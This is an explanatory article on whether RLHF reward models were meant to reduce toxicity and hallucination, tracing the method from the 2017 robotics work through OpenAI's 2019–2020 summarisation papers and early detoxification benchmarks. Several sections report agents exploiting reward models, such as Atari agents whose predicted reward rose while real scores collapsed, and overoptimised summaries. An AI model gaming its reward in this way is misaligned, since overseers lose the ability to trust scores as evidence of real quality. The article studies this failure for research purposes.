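# Were RLHF reward models introduced to reduce toxicity and hallucination, and have they done so?

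## What a reward model is, and what toxicity and hallucination mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare two or more outputs and pick the best one. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's use of RLHF to build ChatGPT made the method famous, and it is still a standard step in training chat assistants.

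*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a technical survey, says in its abstract that RLHF brings a model into line with human preferences and helps to "mitigate issues like toxicity and hallucinations". This is a claim about both the purpose of RLHF and its effect, and the survey itself complicates both. Its introduction traces the method's early popularity to simulated robots and Atari games. Its section on limitations lists hallucination and toxicity among the problems that RLHF-trained models still have, and elsewhere it names errors in the reward model as a primary cause of hallucinations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives a broader motive, saying that RLHF developed as a way to tackle problems whose goal is hard to specify. Avoiding toxic or invented text is one of many such goals.

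### From base model to reward model

Developers begin with a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the training loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log \pi(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. Better prediction lowers the loss, whatever the text. A slur that somebody really posted on a forum counts for as much as a line from an encyclopaedia, and so does a popular falsehood. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch: training rewards a good imitation of the corpus, while users want help.

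In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to continue. It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, and stopped. Both models gave the right name, but the text around it differed. Several training stages separate the two models, so the example doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

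Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first of those stages. Developers keep the same loss but apply it to a much smaller set of prompts with example answers, usually counting only the answer's tokens. The model learns the question-and-answer format and imitates the examples. Chaudhari and colleagues see a weakness in SFT because its data contain no answers marked as bad, so it never penalises a fabrication. Reinforcement learning can, because it works on the model's own outputs and makes the low-scoring ones less likely. This is a reason to expect RLHF to help with hallucination, but only if fabricated answers get low scores.

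The scores come from comparison data. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF for text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to choose the best of four outputs because people had struggled to give consistent absolute ratings. People also often disagreed about which output was best. On two of the tasks, cheerful story continuations and summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with their contract labelers 38% of the time on the stories and 46% on the summaries.

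To make the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that yields a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. They then fit it to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. Write $y_c$ for the answer that the labeler chose and $y_r$ for the one that the labeler rejected. The predicted probability of that choice is

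$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and the loss on each comparison is minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that people will prefer either one is 0.5. A gap of 1 between the scores raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, and a gap of 2 raises it to 0.88. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they picked the other one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

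A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so no particular score means "acceptable". When both answers to a prompt are false, or both are offensive, the labeler still picks one, and training raises its score relative to the other.

Labelers also judge only a tiny fraction of what a model could write, and the reward model extrapolates to the rest. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size that Meta's early Llama models used, there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token answers to a prompt, while developers collect between thousands and millions of comparisons.

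### Pursuing the score

In the last step the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes answers to a stock of prompts and the reward model scores each one. An algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization, then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With no brake on it, the policy can drift into text unlike anything the labelers judged, where a high score may mean nothing. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on a reduced reward,

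$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the model in training. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of that log ratio over the answers that $\pi$ produces.) An answer that $\pi$ gives ten times as often as $\rho$ did costs $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

For any one prompt there is an exact best policy. Define $Z(x) = \sum_y \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and let

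$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The average of $R$, divided by $\beta$, then equals $\log Z(x)$ minus the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

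Suppose a user asks for the birth date of an obscure painter, and the starting model replies with an invented date with probability 80% and "I don't know" with probability 20%. If the reward model scores "I don't know" 1 point higher than the invented date and $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.8 for the invented date and $0.2 \times e \approx 0.54$ for "I don't know", whose probability rises to 40%. The table shows the same calculation for smaller penalties, and for a reward model that scores the invented date 1 point higher instead.

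| $\beta$ | Share of "I don't know" if it scores 1 higher | Share of "I don't know" if it scores 1 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.001% |

The calculation doesn't measure truth. If labelers prefer a confident date to an admission of ignorance, the same procedure almost eliminates the admission. The bottom row is realistic, since Ziegler and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, with rewards scaled to a variance of 1. Real training stops short of the optimum. In a test where they could estimate the best attainable reward, the model was still significantly below it after two million training samples, though longer training largely closed the gap.

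Chaudhari and colleagues point out that because $r$ is in an exponent, an error in the reward model on unfamiliar prompts becomes a much larger error in the policy. A larger $\beta$ limits this damage but equally limits the benefit wherever the reward model is right.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, solves the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward, which equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\rho)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Developers can substitute this expression for $r$ in the pairwise loss, where the prompt term cancels. They then train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

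### Toxicity, hallucination, truthfulness, calibration

Toxicity here means text that a classifier or human raters judge to be rude, hateful, sexual or threatening. Every measure of it depends on somebody's judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) warns in a footnote that a classifier may pass a harmless love story about a heterosexual couple but flag one with queer characters, and that anyone who labels content "unwanted" should specify who doesn't want it. Toxicity is also narrower than harm. Polite instructions for making a bomb are harmful but not toxic, so a model that learns to refuse to give them becomes safer without becoming less toxic.

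Hallucination means made-up content. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the general definition as "plausible yet nonfactual content". Whether a reply counts as a hallucination can depend on the source used to check it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) opens with an example in which a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage.

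A closed-domain hallucination is content that a supplied text does not support, and an open-domain hallucination is content that is false about the world. The reply about Holmes is only a closed-domain hallucination. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) draws nearly the same distinction, between "faithfulness" and "factual" hallucinations. The distinction affects how to read results such as those of Ziegler and colleagues, who counted a summary as accurate if it made only statements that the source supported. A summary that faithfully repeated a mistake in the source would therefore have counted as accurate.

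Truthfulness is whether a model's statements are true, regardless of whether the model internally represents them as true. It overlaps with open-domain hallucination, but the two are not the same. For example, a model that repeats the proverb "You can't teach an old dog new tricks" has invented nothing, but TruthfulQA, a benchmark of such misconceptions, marks the answer wrong because the proverb is false. A model can also avoid all false statements by answering "I don't know" to every question, but it would be useless.

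A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. OpenAI checked this for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, taking the probability of each option letter as the model's confidence. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which measures truthfulness, nevertheless went up after RLHF.

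The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests how that could happen. Suppose that, on some set of questions, the starting model gives its most likely answer a probability of 60%, and that answer is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer 1 point higher than the alternatives and $\beta$ is 0.5, its probability rises to 92%, but it is still right only 60% of the time.

A preference score combines all these properties with courtesy, length, layout and whatever else influenced the labelers. Each label records which answer was preferred, but not why. If labelers choose a courteous answer with a wrong date over a curt one with the right date, fitting that comparison raises the courteous answer's score, even though the comparison is as consistent with a preference for wrong dates as with one for courtesy. More comparisons can separate the two if courtesy and accuracy vary independently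 across them. Even then, the output is one number, so enough courtesy can offset an error. Lambert regards compressing many dimensions into a single scalar as the best case for any model of preferences. Chaudhari and colleagues add that the number averages over labelers, so it may match no individual's view.

Some developers have split the score for this reason. Chaudhari and colleagues cite work with separate reward models for coherence and factuality. For GPT-4, OpenAI added a reward from classifiers that graded answers against a written rubric, for instance on whether a refusal was appropriate. So when a company says it used RLHF, some of the rewards may not have come from human comparisons.

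### Which comparisons isolate the reward model

A company may report that its model is less toxic or more accurate after RLHF. How much of that improvement we can attribute to the reward model depends on what the company compared the model with.

| Comparison | What differs between the two models | What a gap in results measures |
|---|---|---|
| Final model against base model | Everything after pretraining: SFT, comparisons, reward model, reinforcement learning | Post-training as a whole |
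| RLHF against SFT | Comparisons, reward model, reinforcement learning | What the reward stage added to imitation |
| RLHF against other uses of the same comparisons | The method that turned the data into a model | What this method added to the data |
| More against less reward optimisation | $\beta$, or the length of training | The effect of pursuing one reward harder |

Comparing a final model with its base model cannot isolate the reward model's effect. Comparing an RLHF model with an SFT model narrows the difference to the reward stage, but that stage includes new human labels as well as the reward model. Only the comparisons in the last two rows hold those labels fixed.

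Some published figures fall short of even the first row. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing how often models produce toxic text, OpenAI reported toxic output 0.73% of the time for GPT-4 and 6.48% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was less toxic on this test, but the figures don't show whether the reward model was responsible, because these are two separate models and OpenAI had also used RLHF on GPT-4's predecessors.

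Comparing RLHF with SFT is better, but the result depends on which model RLHF starts from. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each of their models. The SFT model was accurate on 8. A model trained with RLHF directly from the base model was accurate on 26, mostly because it copied whole sentences from the post. A model trained with SFT and then RLHF, the usual order today, was accurate on 11. The gap between 8 and 11 out of 30 could easily be chance. Even a clear gap could be due to the extra human labels, which the SFT model never had.

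Other uses of the same comparisons address that objection. Developers can fine-tune on the winning answers alone, or run DPO. They can also keep the reward model without using reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the top score. In rejection sampling, developers fine-tune on the top-scoring answers. Lambert recommends a simple control for rejection sampling, fine-tuning a second copy on randomly chosen answers. If the copy trained on top-scoring answers does no better, the reward model supplied no useful signal on that task. Lambert interprets the research on DPO as showing that it performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning on the same data, and that the choice of data usually matters far more than the choice between the two methods.

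Changing $\beta$ while keeping the base model, the comparisons and the reward model fixed varies the amount of optimisation. If toxicity falls steadily or fabrication rises steadily as the policy moves away from its starting point, the reward is very probably responsible. Ziegler and colleagues varied $\beta$ in this way on a small model with an artificial reward for positive sentiment. The further they let the policy move, the higher the reward and the less natural the text. Past some point, the score can keep rising while people's real preference falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. A test of one model at one value of $\beta$ cannot show which side of that point it is on.

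## 2017 to 2020: reward models for games, robots and summaries

### Goals that people can recognise but not write down

Reward models came to deep learning through video games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed a limit of reinforcement learning, which worked well when a program could compute the reward, for example from a game's score, but for many tasks nobody knew how to write that program. To train a robot to clean a table, an engineer would have to define "clean" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple definition often lets the robot earn a high reward without doing what the engineer wanted. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI or DeepMind, linked this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values, and thought that a way to communicate our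 real objectives to these systems would be a significant step towards addressing them.

One way around the problem is for a person to demonstrate the task, so that an agent can imitate them or an algorithm can infer a reward from what they did. But movements are hard to demonstrate for a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike ours. Most people can still watch two clips of the robot and pick the better attempt. TIME magazine, which calls Paul Christiano one of the principal architects of RLHF, describes the method's appeal similarly, saying that people don't have to state what they want, only judge whether the AI has done it.

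The reward model began as a way to save human labour, whatever people were judging. In principle, a person could watch everything an agent does and score it directly, but Christiano and colleagues ruled that out because their agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and the researchers put the overall saving in labour at roughly a factor of a thousand. They estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25.

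The idea was older. Lambert traces the roots of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Riad Akrour and colleagues published the same basic approach in 2012 and 2014, learning a reward from preferences and then optimising it, but they used small problems and hand-picked features. Aaron Wilson and colleagues developed a way to ask for comparisons between short stretches of behaviour in 2012, but tested it on simulated answers. TAMER, a system by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, learned a reward from human trainers in much simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues described their contribution as scale. They used neural networks for both the reward and the policy, and robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, compared with four in Akrour's work.

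### How the 2017 method worked

In each comparison, a person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long. The person could choose one, call them equal or decline to compare them, and usually answered within five seconds. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the total went into the same pairwise formula that developers now use for whole answers. Meanwhile, the agent kept training on the predicted reward, and the next clips came from its newest behaviour.

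One adjustment dealt with careless answers. The researchers assumed that a person responds at random 10% of the time, whatever the clips show. If $P$ is the ordinary prediction that the person will choose the first clip, the corrected one is

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.1 \times 0.5.$$

Because $P'$ always lies between 0.05 and 0.95, a single mistaken click adds at most $-\log 0.05 \approx 3$ to the loss, however far apart the two scores are. Without the correction, the loss from a mistake grows with the gap between the scores, and a few mistakes on obvious cases could distort the reward model.

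On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents that learned from 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents that trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, gave mixed results. In Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the game's score, because labelers rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the game gives points only for completed passes. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because very short clips of that game are hard to judge.

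The best-known result had no true reward to match. Using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time, the researchers taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips, land upright and repeat. They also taught another robot to run on one leg, and a car in the game Enduro to stay level with the traffic. It is unclear how to write a reward function for these behaviours. A viewer can also judge them completely from a short clip, whereas a reader can rarely judge a factual claim from the text alone.

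### What happens when the feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. As an agent changes, it reaches situations the early clips didn't show, and a reward model fitted to those clips captures only part of the goal. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the same volley went on indefinitely.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) examined this failure more closely. They combined comparisons with recordings of an expert player, which beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and produced superhuman play in two. They then froze the reward models from their successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward kept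 rising while their real score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly. In runs with continuing feedback, labelers could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common, and Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation.

They also found that well-meant labels can teach an agent the wrong behavior. Annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Agents sometimes got stuck pointlessly repeating those movements because the movements themselves now earned reward.

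Ibarz and colleagues could tell that their agents were exploiting the reward model because a game has a score that researchers can hide from the agent and check afterwards. Summaries and conversations have no such score, so the only check on the reward model is more human judgement, which may share the errors of the judgements it was trained on.

### The first language models

OpenAI published its first results on text in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues were interested in tasks where good example answers are scarce and automatic metrics measure the real goal poorly. Dialogue was an obvious case, since it is hard to define a conversation's purpose without the person taking part in it. Their longer-term reason was that several proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on people and machines communicating in ordinary language. One of these, recursive reward modeling, comes from a 2018 research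 agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues. Under this proposal, people would use AI assistants, themselves trained on reward models, to help evaluate work too difficult to judge alone.

The team trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, to continue book excerpts by 24 tokens, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description, using 5,000 human comparisons for each style. Labelers preferred the new model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. They also preferred the cheerful model's text 77% of the time to that of a model trained on the output of an automatic sentiment classifier.

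Offensive text first came up in the labelers' instructions for the cheerful continuations. Labelers were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and never choose it, even if its attitude was positive. The instructions for the descriptive task and the summaries contain no such rule, and the team did not report how often any of its models wrote offensive text.

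A programming error then tested the rule by accident. While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two changes together left the penalty working as intended. The model was in effect maximising

$$-r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

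and the best policy for this is proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$, which favours fluent text with the lowest scores. The model quickly came to write nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered it after training had finished.

The accident is good evidence that the reward model had learned to detect explicit text and scored it below text that was only sad. With the correct sign, the same scores would have made explicit text rarer. But the original model may have written very little of it when continuing ordinary books, so we can't tell how much difference the rule made. The accident provides no evidence about insults or hate speech.

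### Accurate because copied

The instructions for summaries dealt with hallucination directly. A summary was bad if it included information that was not in the text or, for news articles, a quotation that was not verbatim. The researchers checked 30 summaries of news articles for unsupported statements, in addition to the 30 Reddit summaries from each model.

| Model | Accurate summaries of Reddit posts | Accurate summaries of news articles |
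|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| RLHF without SFT | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| SFT, then RLHF | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

On news articles, as on Reddit posts, RLHF without SFT produced the most accurate summaries, and it did so by copying. That model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers applied RLHF after SFT, the copying rates were only 6% and 30%, and most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. Across both datasets, adding RLHF to SFT raised the number of accurate summaries only from 27 to 31 out of 60, which could be due to chance. When these models paraphrased, they often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together.

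Nobody had told the labelers to reward or penalise copying. Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for why the RLHF model copied so much. The original model copied occasionally and was accurate when it did, so training on accuracy would make it copy more. Labelers may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check a summary. That would explain why they preferred the RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles, a result that worried the team. Labelers also preferred summaries that simply copied the first three sentences to the RLHF model's summaries, in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

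The first RLHF result on hallucination was a large improvement, but a user could have achieved it without machine learning, by copying from the source text. The reward model had learned what the labelers were rewarding. Copying is not an option for tasks without a source text, such as answering a question from memory.

### Made-up facts as a reason for RLHF

The follow-up project paid more attention to hallucination. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) named "making up facts" as an important error that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats no differently from a trivial one. SFT raises the probability of the words in a reference summary. Swapping two people's names in that summary changes two words, and so does substituting two harmless synonyms, but only the swapped names misinform the reader. People comparing summaries can give that error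 more weight.

Imitation can also teach a model to fabricate if the examples contain details missing from their sources. On a standard set of news articles, labelers often preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written reference summary. In the 20 cases where that preference was strongest, the researchers found that 10 of the references contained information missing from the article. They suspected that the references were highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline.

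Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In 2019 labels had streamed in during training, and bad ones often went unnoticed until it was too late. This time the team sent comparisons out in large batches, trained the labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

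Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For an SFT model ten times its size, the figure was 43%. Length accounts for some of the improvement, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries and labelers liked the extra coverage. The team fitted a regression that predicted each choice from which two models were compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. Setting the lengths equal removed about a third of RLHF's advantage over SFT for the 6.7-billion-parameter models.

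Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy. If a summary made even a minor claim that wasn't in the post, its rating could be no higher than 5, and a substantial one lowered it to 4. The RLHF models earned higher accuracy ratings than the SFT models, although they improved most in coverage, meaning how much of the important information they included. Copying doesn't explain the result this time, because 46% of the word pairs in the larger RLHF model's summaries also appeared in the post, compared with 49% for the SFT model of the same size.

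This is much better evidence than the 2019 table that RLHF after SFT can reduce closed-domain hallucination, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model. The SFT models had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while the RLHF models also learned from thousands of hours of paid, carefully supervised labeling. In a fair test, people would have spent the same number of hours writing excellent summaries for SFT. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said they could not afford to collect those summaries.

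One of their side experiments used the reward model without reinforcement learning, by applying best-of-N sampling to the SFT model's summaries. When best-of-N and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labelers judged the summaries to be about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point. The KL divergence for best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is only 3.2 for the best of 64 summaries, while the two main RLHF models ended up at 14 and 18. On this task, then, the reward model and its labels probably mattered more than the algorithm used to optimize the reward.

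### What the reward model got wrong

The reward model could detect some factual errors. The larger version scored a summary above a copy with the people's roles swapped 97% of the time. But Stiennon and colleagues also found faults that a policy could exploit, including a bias toward longer summaries. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, the larger model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

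Another test used posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of each reference summary, a request the post's author had not made. The smaller reward model scored the version with the added question higher about two times out of three, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time. Over 60% of the training posts came from two relationship forums, where people often do ask for advice, which probably explains how the models learned from honest labels to reward this hallucination.

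Even the labelers sometimes preferred an inaccurate summary. In one post, a woman worried that she would burst into tears while shopping for a wedding dress and described trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentioned the bridal party but said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite said. The other was entirely accurate but left out most of the post. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this example to show a conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it isn't typical, but labels like these train a reward model to let coverage make up for an error. In their written instructions, the researchers also listed accuracy third among six qualities, after capturing the essence of the post and clarity, and asked labelers to give more weight to those higher on the list.

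To test how far the scores could be trusted, the team trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, changing only the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with the reference summaries. The summaries improved under light optimisation. As the penalty weakened, labelers liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually its predictions were the opposite of the labelers' choices. This was the first clear overoptimisation curve for a language model trained on human comparisons, and it has the same shape as the frozen-reward results in Atari.

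Random errors in the scores would not produce such a fall. Suppose that a summary's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. Summaries that score 2 points above the mean would then average 1 point above it in true quality, so a higher score would still mean a better summary on average. For quality to drop, the errors must get worse on the kinds of summaries the policy moves toward. That is likely when the policy writes text unlike anything the labelers compared, or when it keeps adding something, such as length, that the reward model scores too highly.

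The same problem arose without human feedback when the team selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models. The practical lesson was to stop optimising at the peak, which requires fresh human judgements to locate it.

### What was an aim by 2020

The 2020 project handled offensive text mostly outside the reward model. Before training, the researchers used simple rules to remove reference summaries with too much profanity and posts on some topics, including graphic sex. The criteria for labelers didn't mention offensiveness, and asking for summaries that matched the style of the post would, if anything, favour a rude summary of a rude post. Stiennon and colleagues warned that their models could still produce biased or offensive summaries, because Reddit posts often contain such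 material, and recommended studying the potential harms before using the models in a product. They also warned that a malicious developer could use human feedback to train a model to write more toxic text.

Their stated motive was broader. They argued that a made-up fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little damage, but that more capable systems will make subtler and more serious mistakes. They therefore thought it worth learning to train models on what people actually want while the stakes are low.

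Christiano (2023) explains the motive more fully in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. In Christiano's view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people evaluate its actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought this impractical because human evaluation is expensive, which made it hard to interest anyone in deeper difficulties, such as a system whose actions look good to its evaluators but aren't. More ambitious proposals, including debate between AI systems and recursive reward modeling, also need a way to learn from expensive judgements, so Christiano wanted to get the basic version working first. Christiano had hoped to move to language models within a year, but a prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano doesn't mention toxicity among the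 reasons, and mentions untruths only once, in a list of future work, as an example of the "more mundane failures" that would also be interesting to fix.

Recollections can oversimplify events, but the papers from the time support this one. All three OpenAI papers mention long-term safety, and none presents reducing toxic text as a goal.

Readers of the retrospective disagreed about whether the work had done more good than harm. Part of the dispute was about how much RLHF adds to SFT, and nobody in the exchange had a controlled experiment. One commenter credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and thought that success had sped up AI development as much as roughly $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano replied that the convenient chat interface and the stronger underlying model mattered more, and that SFT on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, citing comparisons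 between two OpenAI models, one tuned with SFT and the other with RLHF, that showed real but modest differences. The commenter later pointed to the erratic early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which some suspected had not been trained with RLHF, but another reader thought poor training data could explain it. A third suggested, as a "pretty uninformed" guess, that RLHF does little to improve good answers and more to prevent bad ones.

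Another objection was that RLHF has unpredictable side effects. A commenter argued that making toxic replies less likely, for instance, also changes a model's other predictions, because the model does not store toxicity as a separate item that training can remove. Christiano answered that almost all the side effects under discussion also appear after SFT, so they are not a reason to avoid RLHF in particular.

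By 2020, one aim of RLHF for language models was to reduce hallucination in a narrow sense, where accuracy meant agreement with a short post or article that the labeler could read. Labelers in these projects were not asked to check claims against the outside world, and they were told to mark down offensive text only when judging cheerful continuations of book excerpts.

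## 2020 to 2021: toxic and false output become measured problems

While OpenAI was training reward models on summaries, other researchers were developing ways to measure and reduce toxic and false text. Most of them did not use reward models. Their tests later became common ways to evaluate RLHF, and their methods for reducing such text serve as baselines for comparison.

### How RealToxicityPrompts works

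Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, a toxicity test that many developers adopted. They took 100,000 sentences, deliberately including many toxic ones, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and cut each sentence in half. A language model receives the first half, about 12 tokens on average, and generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each.

Perspective API, a commercial classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, then scores each continuation from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that it is toxic. Toxic here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. They also judged 100 GPT-2 texts themselves and agreed with the classifier 80% of the time.

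Their main measure was the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. For GPT-3, it was 87% when the prompt was already toxic and 50% when it wasn't. The other four models they tested did about as badly. These figures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they look more alarming than a rate per continuation would. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk $p$, then

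$$1 - (1 - p)^{25} = 0.5, \qquad p \approx 0.027,$$

so about one toxic continuation in 37 would be enough to produce the 50% figure. (Prompts differ in risk, which makes the true average higher.) Even a rate like that matters in a product. *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper about a language model of the same name, used the same prompts and classifier, and warned that one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be very problematic for applications.

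The problem probably came from the training text. The classifier marked 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic, although OpenAI had tried to exclude offensive parts of Reddit.

### Remedies without a reward model

Gehman and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-2. The simplest blocked a list of slurs and swearwords. Another trained the model further on non-toxic web pages. A third, called PPLM, used a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations during text generation.

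| Remedy | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% |
| Blocked words | 81% | 43% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% |

PPLM has the best scores, but it also had fewer chances to fail. It took 14 seconds per continuation, so the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. If all prompts carried equal risk, the model with further training would have scored about 30% and 10% with 10 continuations, which is better than PPLM.

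Developers can also filter the data before pretraining. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of a web corpus with documents that had high toxicity scores removed. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents and cut the figure for non-toxic prompts from 44% to 17%. Filtering the output of the model trained on unfiltered data worked better, cutting the figure to 5%. That model wrote up to four continuations, and the system returned the first one that a separate classifier passed, or the least toxic if none passed. Using both filters cut the figure to 1%.

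In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only 80 questions and answers. They chose sensitive topics, wrote down how the model should treat each one, and paid a professional writer to answer the questions accordingly. Seventy questions covered broad subjects, such as housing in San Francisco, and ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed areas where the model had done badly. The largest version of GPT-3 had the highest average toxicity score of any size before the fine-tuning and the lowest afterwards. Its accuracy on most standard tests changed by no more than one percentage point.

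As a control, they fine-tuned other copies of the model on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Those copies' toxicity scores also fell, but by less. Exposure to good prose therefore doesn't fully explain the effect of the chosen answers, although part of their advantage may come from their question-and-answer format, which matched the test. Either way, a carefully written SFT dataset is a serious alternative to a reward model.

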